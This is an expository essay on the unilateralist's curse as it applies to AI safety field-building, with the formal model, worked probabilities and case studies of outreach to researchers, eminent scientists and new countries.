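# The Unilateralist's Curse in AI Safety Field-Building

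## AI safety field-building and who can start things alone

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. It consists of technical research on how to make AI systems behave as their designers intend and how to check that they do, along with work on law, policy and public argument. The possible harms are very large. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, a February 2026 article from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes dangers including that humanity could lose control of its future to highly intelligent AI systems, and that a dangerous group could use such systems to gain and keep unprecedented power over other people.

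AI safety field-building enlarges or shapes the community working on AI risk through outreach, training, founding and funding organizations, and campaigning. Field-builders mostly find people who might solve the research problems, money to pay them, or an audience of voters and officials, rather than doing the research themselves. Much of this work starts when a student or video maker decides to do some outreach, a few researchers decide to leave their jobs and found an organization, or an activist decides to launch a campaign for a law or a halt to AI development.

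In AI safety field-building, one person or small group can often go ahead with a project whatever the rest of the field thinks, but the consequences reach everyone who shares the goal. A clumsy campaign, for example, can make legislators wary of the next group that asks for a meeting. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies this kind of decision in general. An initiative is an action that affects everyone who shares the goal, and a unilateralist situation is one in which each of several actors can start (or block) an initiative whatever the others think. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of harmful initiatives to start too often when each actor in such a situation follows only their own estimate of the initiative's worth.

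### Why so many people can go ahead

Nobody needs a license to do AI safety work, and ordinary law is almost the only constraint on it. The field has no equivalent of a medical board that could forbid someone to start a reading group, register a charity or organize a protest in the name of reducing AI risk.

The costs are often low too. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026) announced a platform for AI safety donors and a $1 million round for quick grants of $5,000 to $50,000. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years a common first stop for newcomers, made grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects, according to a summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Plenty of outreach costs less than these grants, and some requires only a person's spare time.

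Larger projects need a funder, but founders can apply to several. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (1 November 2026) lists thirteen. The largest, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), opened a call in September 2026 for founders willing to start new AI safety organizations, offering from $200,000 for a first attempt to more than $200 million for an organization ready to grow. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes grants mainly for the investor Jaan Tallinn, around forty people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 from which they can approve quick grants. A founder whom one funder turns down can try another, and no committee can make one funder's refusal binding on the rest.

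Not everyone can start an AI safety initiative. A research institute needs senior staff, who are scarce, and a lobbyist needs contacts in government. Incubators and funders look for a track record, which in practice often means having completed a selective research fellowship. Fewer people can start larger initiatives at short notice. But a few capable actors are enough to create a unilateralist situation, provided none of them needs the others' consent.

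### How large the field is

*How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, January 2023) estimated the number at about 400 full-time equivalents, up from an earlier estimate of 300. Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

A much more detailed count from September 2025 lists each organization with an estimate of its staff. It includes 68 active technical organizations with about 620 full-time equivalents and 45 non-technical ones (policy, governance, advocacy) with 489, for a total of roughly 1,100 people. An exponential curve fitted to the years since 2010 shows the number of technical organizations growing by 24% a year and their staff by 21%. A straight line fits the non-technical side better, though its growth picked up around 2023.

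These figures are less reliable than they look. A handful of organizations appear on both lists. The list gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley ten technical staff, but a researcher there put the true number at about 18. It overcounts the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, listing 25 people when perhaps a quarter of the work there concerns the risks that the count is meant to track. Academics who work on safety outside organizations with that label are mostly missing, so the total is probably too low on balance.

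80,000 Hours estimates that "a few thousand people" are focused on the most important challenges from AI in 2026. This figure and the 1,100 cover different things, so comparing them doesn't show how much the field grew. The training pipeline has certainly widened, though. An April 2026 estimate projected that technical research fellowships alone would graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people during the year, around twice the field's whole headcount in September 2025, though not all of these graduates will stay in the field.

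Money has grown faster than staff. Manifund's table lists Coefficient Giving at $409 million for AI safety in 2025, roughly 70% of the total from funders with a figure for that year. Its expected $1 billion for 2026 covers all catastrophic risks, so it isn't comparable with the 2025 figure. The other twelve funders total about $157 million for 2025 and an expected $850 million for 2026. This comparison is rough because two of the twelve have no 2025 figure, some money is counted twice when it passes through more than one funder, and part of the 2026 total is a forecast. Three of the twelve made no AI safety grants in 2025, including the OpenAI Foundation, which is expected to give $250 million in 2026.

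The unilateralist's curse depends on how many actors could start a particular initiative on their own, and nobody has counted them. Headcount is a poor substitute because most of those 1,100 people are employees doing a job that somebody else defined. The number of funders, and of founders with access to them, is probably a better measure, and both seem to be rising. Coefficient's influence as a funder limits who can act alone, at least on projects too expensive to run without it, but a $20,000 project doesn't depend on it.

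### Disagreement about what helps

If everyone in the field agreed on which initiatives were harmful, nobody would start a harmful one, no matter how many people could. The risk therefore depends largely on whether well-informed people disagree about whether an initiative would do more good than harm. If they disagreed only about how much good it would do, they would all let it go ahead.

*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviews are now old for this field, but they covered the right questions: what could go wrong with AI, which research direction or other activity would reduce the risk most, whether that activity could backfire, and what big mistakes the AI safety community had made. There was no consensus on the mistakes, and several of the complaints conflicted. Some respondents thought the community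 had been too insular, while others thought it had put people off by pushing weird or extreme views. Some also criticized the community for ignoring policy for too long, for advocating a pause in AI development, or for supporting the leading AI companies and so helping to set off a race between them.

Each of these is a judgment about past field-building. Someone who thinks the field is too insular will want more outreach, while someone who thinks it has frightened people off may want less, or a different kind. The respondents also disagreed about the danger itself, so they are unlikely to rank the remedies the same way. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned AI system (one whose goals differ from those of its operators) takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Four thought it likely that progress would become extremely fast once AI could do AI research,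 and one thought it unlikely.

The interviewer chose respondents partly for diversity of opinion, which would exaggerate the range of views in the field. On the other hand, every respondent already accepted that AI might be an existential risk, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took part, although it is one of the field's oldest organizations and several respondents criticized it. These gaps would understate the range. Seventeen interviews are too few to estimate how common each view is, but they do show that senior people held opposed views on outreach and policy campaigns, which is enough for the argument.

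More recent evidence comes from grantmaking in 2026, and I think it is stronger because real money was at stake. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now consults a panel of nine outside organizations on proposed grants where, in its words, "the balance of potential positive and negative impacts is in live debate". The panel advises the fund but can't veto a grant. Manifund reports that the fund asked the panel to review 30 to 35 proposals and give a positive opinion, a negative opinion or an abstention on each. The fund's main round that year recommended 115 grants. Even if many of the disputed proposals were not among those 115, a funder with years of experience found a few dozen projects in one year that informed people weren't sure would do good or harm.

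Organizations in the field are split in the same way. PauseAI campaigns for governments to pause AI development, and Stop AI wants a permanent ban on building anything smarter than a human. Yet the September 2025 count also includes safety researchers inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies that a pause or a ban would stop. All of these efforts may help in different ways, but many of the people involved don't believe so.

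### The curse in plain words

Suppose a popular television show offers each of ten AI safety groups in one country the same prime-time segment on AI risk, with actors dressed as killer robots. Nine groups decline because they think the segment would make the subject look silly for years. The tenth accepts because it thinks any attention is better than none, and the segment airs.

Suppose also that the nine were right. All ten groups wanted the same thing, and their judgments may have been quite accurate on average, with some too pessimistic and some too optimistic. The most optimistic group still decided the outcome, because one acceptance was enough. If the show had approached only two groups, there is a decent chance that both would have declined. Adding more sincere, competent people to the field makes it more likely that one of them will overrate a bad idea enough to try it.

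The same arrangement is harmless or even useful when an idea is good. If the segment would have helped, the over-cautious groups could have turned it down without doing any damage, as long as one group said yes. The curse is therefore that harmful initiatives start too often, and it can exist in a group that isn't generally reckless.

Bostrom and colleagues took their examples from outside field-building, mostly from science and technology. In one, twenty technologically advanced nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols; nineteen decide against it and the twentieth goes ahead. A real example is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had virtually no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, had a dozen or two shipped from England, expecting little harm and some hunting.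 The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. One landowner's decision was enough, regardless of how many others had considered introducing rabbits and decided against it.

Stuart Armstrong used the name "unilateralist's curse" in the title of a 2012 paper. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg circulated a working paper in 2013 and submitted their article to *Social Epistemology* in November 2014. The journal published it online on 26 January 2016.

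The idea comes from auction theory, where economists had long known of the winner's curse, the tendency for the winning bid to be higher than the item is worth. Suppose a jar holds $20 in coins, and five people bid what they think it contains: $14, $17, $20, $23 and $26. The average guess is exactly right, but the person who guessed $26 wins the jar and loses $6. With fifty equally skilled bidders, the highest guess would probably be further off and the winner's loss larger.

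Starting a campaign has the same structure as winning the jar, in that the most optimistic estimate determines what happens and more people make the optimism worse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the actors' aims differ, since a bidder wants a good purchase for themselves and the unilateralist wants to serve the common good. The winning bidder also bears the six-dollar loss alone and discovers it that evening by counting the coins, whereas a field-builder who misjudges a campaign shares the loss with everyone else working on AI risk and may never find out about it.

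## Why the most optimistic judgment decides

In the television example, the error is toward acting too often, since ten groups of ordinary competence end up with a bad project that a typical one of them would turn down. Bostrom and colleagues quantify this with a small model in which N actors can each start the same initiative. The initiative has a true value V*, which is positive if it would help the shared goal and negative if it would harm it. No actor knows V*, but each has an estimate of it, equal to V* plus an error d.

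The errors are independent and follow the same distribution F, where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. Each actor follows the naive rule, acting if and only if their own estimate is positive. The initiative happens if at least one actor acts, and it makes no difference if more do.

### The formula

Suppose the initiative is harmful, so V* is below zero. An actor wrongly approves it when V* + d is greater than zero, which happens when the error d is greater than −V*. If the true value is −1, for instance, only an actor who overrates the initiative by more than 1 will start it. F(−V*) is the probability that an error stays at or below that level, so the probability p that one actor makes the mistake is

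p = 1 − F(−V*).

For nobody to start the initiative, all N actors have to judge it correctly. Each does so with probability 1 − p, and because the errors are independent these probabilities multiply to (1 − p)^N. The probability P that at least one actor makes the mistake is whatever remains:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

Each additional actor multiplies the chance of a safe outcome by another number below one, so P approaches one as N grows. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove this in *The Unilateralist's Curse* and note one exception. If errors have an upper limit and the initiative's harm exceeds it, nobody overrates the initiative enough to act on it, and P stays at zero however many actors there are.

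### An outreach program that does mild harm

Suppose a program that sends speakers into secondary schools to warn pupils about AI would do mild harm, perhaps by frightening parents and making schools wary of better programs later. Say its true value is −1, and the errors in estimates of it follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of estimates then fall within 1 of the true value.

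A single actor wrongly approves the program about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor starts it is 49.9% with four actors, 58% with five, and 82% with ten. (Bostrom and colleagues write that four actors take the figure past 50%, but their formula gives 49.9%.) The chance rises with the number of actors even though no individual's judgment gets worse. The table also shows the chance that somebody starts the program when the harm is milder or more serious.

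| Number of actors | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 77% | 49.9% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 97% | 37% |

Mildly harmful ideas are the most likely harmful ones to be acted on. Ten actors start an initiative with a true value of −2 only about 21% of the time, because hardly anyone overrates it by that much. But the average damage, which is the size of the harm multiplied by the chance that it happens, is greatest when the harm is about as large as a typical error in judgment, because such ideas look reasonable to a fair number of competent people and still do noticeable damage. For ten actors, the average damage is about 0.5 when the true value is −0.5, 0.8 when it is −1, and 0.4 when it is −2.

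In the formula, the harm and the size of the errors affect the result only through their ratio. If all ten actors halved their errors, the chance that somebody starts the school program would fall from 82% to 21%. Doubling the program's harm would have the same effect, because the harm would be easier to recognize. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigning for AI systems that might have morally significant mental states, gives a simpler calculation. Ten organizations each have a 90% chance of correctly judging whether to turn the subject into a national political issue. Waiting would be better, but the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is about 65%. If each organization cut its error rate from 10% to 3%, that chance would drop to about 26%.

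If the school program were instead good, with a true value of +1, the pupils would miss out only if all ten actors badly underrated it. The chance of that in the model is about one in a hundred million, whereas a lone actor would reject the program 16% of the time.

The formula also takes the harm as given, so it doesn't show what share of the initiatives that start are harmful. That share depends on how many of the ideas are bad to begin with. Suppose ideas are as likely to be bad as good, and their true values follow the same bell curve as the errors, as Bostrom and colleagues assume elsewhere in their paper. If one actor decides alone, a quarter of the initiatives that start are harmful. With five actors the share is 40%, and with ten it is 45%. Since half of the ideas were harmful to begin with, ten people each exercising sensible judgment have filtered out very little. The share would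 be lower in a field where most ideas are good, but extra actors would still raise it.

### Honest and unbiased people are enough

As in the television example, nobody in the model is selfish. People in it are also not too optimistic on average, since their errors are as often negative as positive.

Selfishness and optimism would make things worse. Suppose the founders of the school program would each gain a salary and some status from it, and that they value these as much as half a unit of true value. They would then approve the program as readily as unselfish people approve an idea with a true value of −0.5, and the chance that at least one of ten founders starts it would rise from 82% to 98%. Overestimating the program's value by half a unit on average would have the same effect. But either bias is a separate problem from the curse, because it would lead even a lone actor to approve the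 program 31% of the time.

The people in a position to act are likely to be somewhat optimistic. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* mentions that people tend to favor ideas they came up with themselves. In discussing who should have a vote, Bostrom and colleagues also raise the possibility that some people can't carry out an initiative because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never developed the means. For example, someone who dislikes school outreach doesn't recruit speakers for it, so the groups that have speakers ready tend to view it more favorably than others who have thought about it.

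A field could also lean toward pessimism, which would offset some of the curse. If everyone underrated the school program by one unit on average, the chance that at least one of ten actors starts it would be 21%. But the offset shrinks as the field grows, and with about thirty such actors the chance rises to 50%.

The model's result depends on the naive rule. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a game-theoretic post on the 2016 paper, criticizes informal discussions for presenting the curse as something that happens to altruists in general, when the result holds for altruists who take their own estimate at face value. An actor who considers the decisive case, in which nobody else would act, has a reason to doubt a favorable estimate before acting on it. Whether real people reason this way is an empirical question.

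### Why the same people would vote correctly

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem that appears to imply the opposite. *Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states it for a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. If each member has the same probability of choosing correctly, above one half, and members are right or wrong independently of one another, then the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

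The actors in the school example meet these conditions, since each judges the program correctly about 84% of the time. If five of them voted, a majority would wrongly approve the program about 3% of the time. With ten voters, six or more would wrongly approve it about 0.2% of the time. But when each can act alone, adding actors raises the chance that someone wrongly starts the program, from 58% with five actors to 82% with ten.

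Both results follow from the same set of estimates. In a vote, an actor who overrates the program tends to cancel out one who underrates it. When anyone can act alone, only the highest estimate counts. The average of ten estimates of the school program will usually be close to −1, whereas the highest of the ten is about +0.5 on average and rises slowly as more actors join. For this reason, Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the obverse of Condorcet's theorem, although they describe the theorem as a result about a group's average estimate when it is about majority votes.

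### When everyone reads the same things

Both the formula for P and Condorcet's theorem assume independent errors, which is the least realistic assumption in either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because of common causes, such as evidence they have all seen or concepts and methods they all learned. In AI safety, many newcomers pass through similar fellowships, and people who have never met may have formed their view of public outreach from the same two or three essays.

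One way to model this is to split each actor's error into a shared part and a private part. If the two parts vary equally, any two actors' errors have a correlation of 0.5. Each actor alone still approves the school program 16% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten starts it falls from 82% to about 54%. The tenth actor adds less risk because their judgment largely repeats those of the other nine. With about 65 actors, the chance rises back above 80%.

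The 54% is an average over very different situations. Somebody starts the program 98% of the time when the shared part of the error is optimistic by a typical amount (one standard deviation), but only about 8% of the time when it is pessimistic by the same amount. A field whose members think alike should therefore make mistakes in clusters. A misleadingly encouraging opinion poll could prompt several bad campaigns in one season, and after a public embarrassment people may start almost nothing and pass up some programs they should start.

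Correlation also makes the group a worse judge. The average of the ten estimates wrongly favors the school program less than 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but about 9% of the time if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that defining the problem more carefully doesn't solve this. Independence is a safe assumption once we hold fixed everything that affects several voters at once, including the evidence they share. But in a particular case that evidence may be misleading. If an innocent defendant confesses in court to protect the real murderer, for example, most of the judges will probably be wrong. An observer usually can't tell whether the evidence is misleading without already knowing the right answer.

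*The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, a post critical of how people use the idea, makes a similar point by describing a population in which most people take their opinions from one guru. Anything the guru favors has majority support and anything the guru opposes looks unilateral, even though the majority view reflects only one person's judgment. For a group that wants to run the school program, nine refusals are strong evidence against it if each group investigated separately, but much weaker evidence if all nine were persuaded by the same critical essay.

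Nobody seems to have measured how closely errors correlate in AI safety, so the 0.5 is only an illustration. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, senior people disagreed about outreach and about campaigning for a pause, which suggests that the true correlation is well short of 1. The curse is probably weaker in this field than the simple formula implies, and the majority is probably less reliable than Condorcet's theorem implies.

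### Actors who differ from one another

The model gives every actor the same accuracy. If nine careful groups instead made errors half the usual size, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one of them would start the school program. Adding a tenth group whose errors are twice the usual size raises the chance of a start to 44%, and the tenth group is among those choosing to start in about 70% of the cases where the program starts. A field can improve its average judgment substantially and still have this problem, because the least reliable actor able to go ahead has so much influence.

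Attitudes to risk have a similar effect. A cautious actor may refuse to act on an estimate barely above zero, which amounts to having a higher action threshold. If all ten actors in the original example insisted on an estimate above 1, somebody would start the school program 21% of the time. If nine insisted on it and the tenth kept to the naive rule, the figure would be 32%. The boldest actor may have assessed the gamble as accurately as the others and simply been more willing to take it.

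In that case it's no longer obvious that the bold actor made a mistake. The same problem arises when actors only partly share their goals. Dietrich notes that when members of a group have the same preferences, a choice between two actions has a correct answer for the group. If everyone wants the cheaper of two day trips, people can be wrong about which one is cheaper. But if some want the seaside instead, there may be no fact about which trip is right for the group.

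A PauseAI organizer and a safety researcher at Anthropic presumably both want to avoid a catastrophe, but they may differ in how much they value the benefits of advanced AI or care which company builds it first. When they disagree about a campaign for a halt, part of the disagreement may be about what the campaign would achieve, and the model describes that part well. The rest is about what each of them wants, and better estimates won't remove it. The campaign still harms people who never agreed to it, which economists call a negative externality. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* treats the curse as a special case of negative externalities but warns that remedies for the curse don't reliably work where goals conflict. Persuading a rival that their estimate is too high only helps if the estimate was why they acted.

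The model also assumes that an initiative has the same value whoever carries it out, which is false of most outreach. Experienced teachers, for example, might run the school program better than two enthusiastic students. The essay on digital minds argues that this makes the curse more damaging. Groups with poor judgment are more likely both to start a bad project and to run it badly, so its actual value is lower than if an average group had run it. But if the experienced teachers declined because they were busy, their refusal is little evidence of whether the program is a good idea, and the students need to ask whether they are the right people to run it.

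### A checklist for real cases

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* lists six conditions for the curse and says they need only hold approximately. The sixth, that the initiative becomes too likely as the number of actors grows, follows from the others. The checklist below restates the first five and adds two questions based on the model's other assumptions.

1. Could at least two actors start the initiative without the others' consent? Include those who considered it and quietly decided against it, since they are easy to overlook. If it takes several willing actors together, the pull toward action is weaker.
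2. Do these actors want roughly the same result? If they don't, the case is at least partly a conflict of interests, and asking who overestimated what will miss some of it.
3. Would the effects fall on everyone who shares the goal? A badly run reading group, for instance, mostly wastes its own members' evenings.
4. Is one start enough to produce most of the effect? A leaked document is public after the first leak. Ten tutoring schemes help more students than one, so if tutoring works, each group that wrongly holds back costs something, and the model's reassuring result for good initiatives no longer applies.
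5. Do informed people disagree about whether the initiative would do more good than harm, and did they reach their views separately? If everyone's view comes from one source, count them as nearer to one actor than to ten.
6. Is each actor going by their own estimate? A binding vote or a firm custom of asking first would already have changed the situation.
7. How hard would the initiative be to undo? Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse survives in a milder form when an action is reversible. People still waste resources on reversing it, they may not notice the harm in time, and actors who disagree can end up in a costly tug-of-war.

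## Outreach programs

Outreach is harder to undo than most field-building. A group can close a fellowship that isn't working, but it can't take back what an audience has heard, and the audience may not distinguish that group from everyone else who worries about AI.

Outreach can also distort a group's message. In its early years, 80,000 Hours promoted "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job, often in finance, to donate much of the salary. It thought this was a good option, though not necessarily the best, and welcomed the easy publicity. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, many people still believe that earning to give is its top recommendation, despite several statements to the contrary. The idea also became associated with the rest of effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible that supplied much of AI safety's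 early money and talent.

A poor first impression can make people less willing to hear from others. 80,000 Hours imagines a newcomer who asks every sympathetic millionaire for money before thinking through the objections. The donors refuse, and become less willing to meet anyone with a similar idea. Larger failures do wider damage. Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he was earning to give. When his company collapsed and prosecutors charged him with fraud in December 2022, the reputations of the causes he had supported suffered too. Explaining how powerful AI could become also gives listeners a reason to build it, as well as to worry about it.

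### Which harms fit the model

Two speakers at an effective altruism conference in London in 2018 gave a talk on indirect effects like these. They argued that the effects a founder overlooks are probably negative on balance, partly because of the unilateralist's curse, in which the person who misses a problem is the one who goes ahead. They also argued that effective altruism was doing unusually well for a social movement, so by regression to the mean, an arbitrary change was more likely to make it worse than better. This second argument is weak because people don't choose projects at random, and it would hardly have applied just after the FTX collapse.

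The speakers said a project can take up other people's time, a harm that is easy to miss. A group called Intentional Insights did so much spammy marketing that senior staff at other organizations had to spend time persuading it to stop. The speakers also said that founders learn skills and that local groups find out what works by trying different approaches. The first person to present a subject can do lasting good by presenting it carefully, particularly if the next person would have done it badly. The speakers thought it was much easier to do harm by accident in a new field such as AI policy than in global development, where there is more evidence about what works.

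80,000 Hours lists six ways to set back a cause: making mistakes through inexperience or poor judgment, damaging its reputation, diverting money and staff from better uses, locking in a bad choice, crowding out people who would have done better, and making the field harder to coordinate. 80,000 Hours treats the unilateralist's curse as one kind of mistake, but the model is also relevant to other items on the list. The model applies whenever several people could each have started the same project and a single start causes most of the harm.

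Lock-in fits the unilateralist's curse well, because any of several groups can be the first to give a new audience a slogan, which later groups inherit. Reputational harm fits when it comes from a stunt that other groups considered and rejected, such as the television segment with killer robots. The harm from FTX doesn't fit, because nobody was considering whether a fraud would help the cause. Crowding out fits only partly, because one announcement may be enough to discourage everyone else, but the harm depends on who made it, whereas in the model a project is equally good whoever runs it.

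The remaining harms are ordinary drawbacks and errors. A founder who diverts money needs a donor's agreement, which gives at least one other person the chance to object. Each newcomer makes coordination slightly harder, but no single arrival does most of the damage. Scared Straight, a program meant to reduce crime, turned out to increase it, and would have done so even if only one charity had been able to run it. Preventing that kind of mistake takes better evidence, and a vote among equally ill-informed colleagues wouldn't help much.

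80,000 Hours expects that cautious people, who need these warnings least, will be the most likely to follow them. This is a serious problem in the model because, as in the school example, one bold actor among nine cautious ones noticeably raises the chance that someone will start a harmful program. The nine who followed the warnings will also have dropped some good ideas.

### Researchers who build AI

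One behavioral scientist proposed recruiting all capabilities researchers, the people who make AI more capable, into safety work until somebody solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Volunteers would talk to researchers one at a time, learn which arguments worked, and train newcomers to train others. The scientist emailed several people for their opinions, and one replied publicly so that the others could save time by saying where they agreed.

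This critic thought the plan was unlikely to work and risky. More than 10,000 people had attended NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in 2019, and there were hundreds of thousands of AI researchers and engineers in total. Some prominent researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments and remained unconvinced. A researcher who heard a poor version of them might dismiss AI risk more confidently, or object to an organized effort to convert people one by one. Telling so many people why AI might be a big deal could also give a reckless few the idea of racing to build it.

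The critic also doubted that recruiting capabilities researchers would slow capabilities work much. Suppose each doubling of effort in a field yields the same amount of progress, and 100,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety. Moving 100 people from capabilities to safety makes the safety field 10% larger and the capabilities field only 0.1% smaller. Nearly all the benefit comes from the extra safety research, so equally skilled safety researchers from any other background would help about as much. A supporter of the plan replied that fewer than a thousand people were pushing general AI forward, and suggested practicing on lower-stakes audiences first. The critic agreed that the smaller number made the task more feasible, but still doubted that better arguments would be enough. The proposer accepted many of the criticisms. Nobody seems to have reported what happened to the plan.

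Smaller efforts of the same kind have had mildly encouraging results. In February and March 2022 an interviewer discussed AI risk with 97 AI researchers, nearly all of them chosen from submissions to two leading conferences. Five or six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% said the interview had led them to do something new at work. About 95% replied to the follow-up, which suggests that few had taken offense. But the study had no comparison group, and some of the lasting effects on beliefs could have been greater skepticism.

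The nonprofit Arkose held one-on-one calls with 311 machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. Of the 52% who filled in a survey just after their first call, 78% said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or 41% of everyone Arkose spoke to, assuming no one else benefited. Arkose estimated that each call cost around $1,000, which would be cheap if the acceleration was real and lasted. Arkose also sent a form six months later and reported that people had taken various concrete steps, but without a comparison group it's hard to know how many would have taken them anyway.

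The survey couldn't detect the harm that critics of such outreach fear most. Arkose arranged 179 of its calls by emailing researchers who had published at major conferences, and anyone irritated by the email presumably didn't book a call. Arkose closed in 2025 for lack of money. Several funders told Arkose that it was close to their bar for funding, but most gave little or no explanation. When asked about their reasons, Arkose guessed that the funders might have worried about putting senior researchers off the subject. If so, they gave up a benefit that had been measured only roughly to avoid a risk that nobody had measured.

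### Eminent scientists

There are many thousands of machine learning researchers, so a bad conversation with one of them does little harm, but a bad approach to someone like Terence Tao, a celebrated mathematician at UCLA, would be harder to make up for. In June 2022 P., a pseudonymous poster on the forum LessWrong, published a draft email asking Tao to consider working on alignment. A second draft urged Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, to immediately assemble a team of top scientists to work on the problem. P. planned to send the emails unless readers argued successfully against it by June 23.

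Several readers tried to dissuade P. from writing to Tao. One argued that every approach used up some of Tao's limited patience, perhaps even approaches to other scientists, since scientists talk to each other. Another worried about the precedent, because nobody knew how many people were already writing to Tao. A third found the draft pushy and thought it would do mild harm if Tao read it. A reader with a background in mathematics pointed out that cranks already pestered Tao on his blog, and that he would probably see an emotional appeal from a stranger as another crank message. P. then learned that someone with a much better chance would soon contact Tao, and left the approach to that person. P. still planned to write to Hassabis. A reader later asked for news, but the discussion records no result from either approach.

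If each email uses up a little of Tao's patience, the problem resembles overfishing, where no single boat does much damage. The unilateralist's curse applies more directly if one clumsy approach could put him off for good. A later post, *Terry Tao is hosting an “AI to Assist Mathematical Reasoning” workshop*, suggested using the event to interest him in alignment but warned that a poorly prepared attempt might have that effect. One reader complained of hearing several times a year that Tao should be recruited, with no reason given except that he is famously clever. When so many people have the same idea, some of them will probably overrate their own email. One of P.'s readers, however, expected an assistant to discard the message unread, in which case it would do neither good nor harm.

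Schmied (2026) recounts in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* that Holden Karnofsky, a longtime grantmaker in the field, has heard many stories of safety workers doing real damage by annoying the wrong person. These stories show that people believe this happens, but without names or details, an outsider can't check whether anyone's career or policy changed as a result.

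Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, proposed a prestigious fellowship that would pay scientists perhaps $5 million for a year's work on alignment. He had avoided sharing the plan widely because he worried that a lone crypto millionaire making such an offer might look like a crackpot and damage the field's reputation. Instead, he spent months asking well-placed people and organizations to take it on. None did, and he published the plan in March 2023, by which time he thought a worldwide halt to AI development was more urgent.

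Colbourn also worried that brilliant recruits might decide that the risk was small or the money in AI attractive, and go on to build the technology themselves. He cited OpenAI as a precedent. He later suggested that a general aversion to such risks had probably put funders off. Nobody ran even the two-week trial retreat he proposed, so there is no evidence on whether the plan would have produced good research or the backlash he feared.

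A much cheaper approach worked on Scott Aaronson, a well-known computer scientist. Commenters on his blog asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. Jan Leike of OpenAI then made him an offer, and Aaronson joined the company for a year. By Colbourn's account, the commenters' question started the process. Aaronson was an easier target than Tao because he already knew the arguments and had said he might be willing. But a rule that only official representatives may approach famous people would have prohibited the commenters' question.

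Advice on approaching celebrities and wealthy donors has tended toward such a rule. A commenter on *MacKenzie Bezos signs the Giving Pledge* argued that high-value outreach is especially prone to the unilateralist's curse and that individuals should leave it to responsible organizations. *EA will likely get more attention soon* also discourages individual approaches, but asks anyone who personally knows a very rich person to tell Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. This is a sensible compromise where such an organization exists, because a well-connected newcomer can still help. It works less well for outreach to mathematicians, where P. learned only by accident that someone else was already planning to write.

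### Students and new countries

The first person to translate a book or start a student group in a country may choose the words that the whole country uses afterward, even though the work looks harmless. Todd (2018), in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*, argued for delay for this reason, using China as the main example. An early Chinese name for effective altruism implied great self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and resembled the name of a political ideology, which might have displeased the government. One possible translation of "existential risk" was very close to the title of a computer game. Todd added that the available English books were already out of date and that mass outreach oversimplifies complicated ideas.

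He recommended starting with personal conversations among people who knew both the ideas and the local culture, and publishing only after a community of around 100 people had tested the material. Wang, a Chinese national living in the West, and someone involved in the German and Swiss effective altruism organization both broadly agreed with starting this way. Two introductory books had come out in German, but much of the more advanced material existed only in English. The organization found it hard to correct the impression that the movement was mainly about giving to charity, and many media articles about it quoted the philosopher Peter Singer's views on infanticide.

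The main objection came from a reader named David, who thought Todd had treated translation and mass publicity as the same thing. Several small groups wanted texts in their own language for their members, and without them they would struggle through English or improvise. David also questioned how permanent the lock-in was, since a dozen people who have read an outdated book can read a newer one, even if a newspaper-reading public may never revise its first impression. This objection seems right for small groups. It also matters for the curse, because a text that circulates among twenty people has little effect on anyone else, whereas a national launch affects every later group.

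Todd's advice and David's objection had some influence on what followed, or were at least consistent with it. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was looking for bilingual people to help translate web material on AI safety and related subjects. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, on keeping AI under human control, and *The Precipice*, on existential risk, came out in Chinese. *Working on global priorities and outreach in China* credits a growing group of specialists with supporting these translations, and still advises against broad outreach that loses nuance. Nobody has compared China with a country where enthusiasts moved faster, so it's impossible to tell whether the delay prevented harm or just set the field back a few years.

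A new group can also do damage if it deters others from starting one and then goes inactive. 80,000 Hours has heard from several people who decided against starting a local effective altruism group because one already existed, and the existing group then went inactive. In such cases, the founder may have been right that a group was a good idea but failed to follow through.

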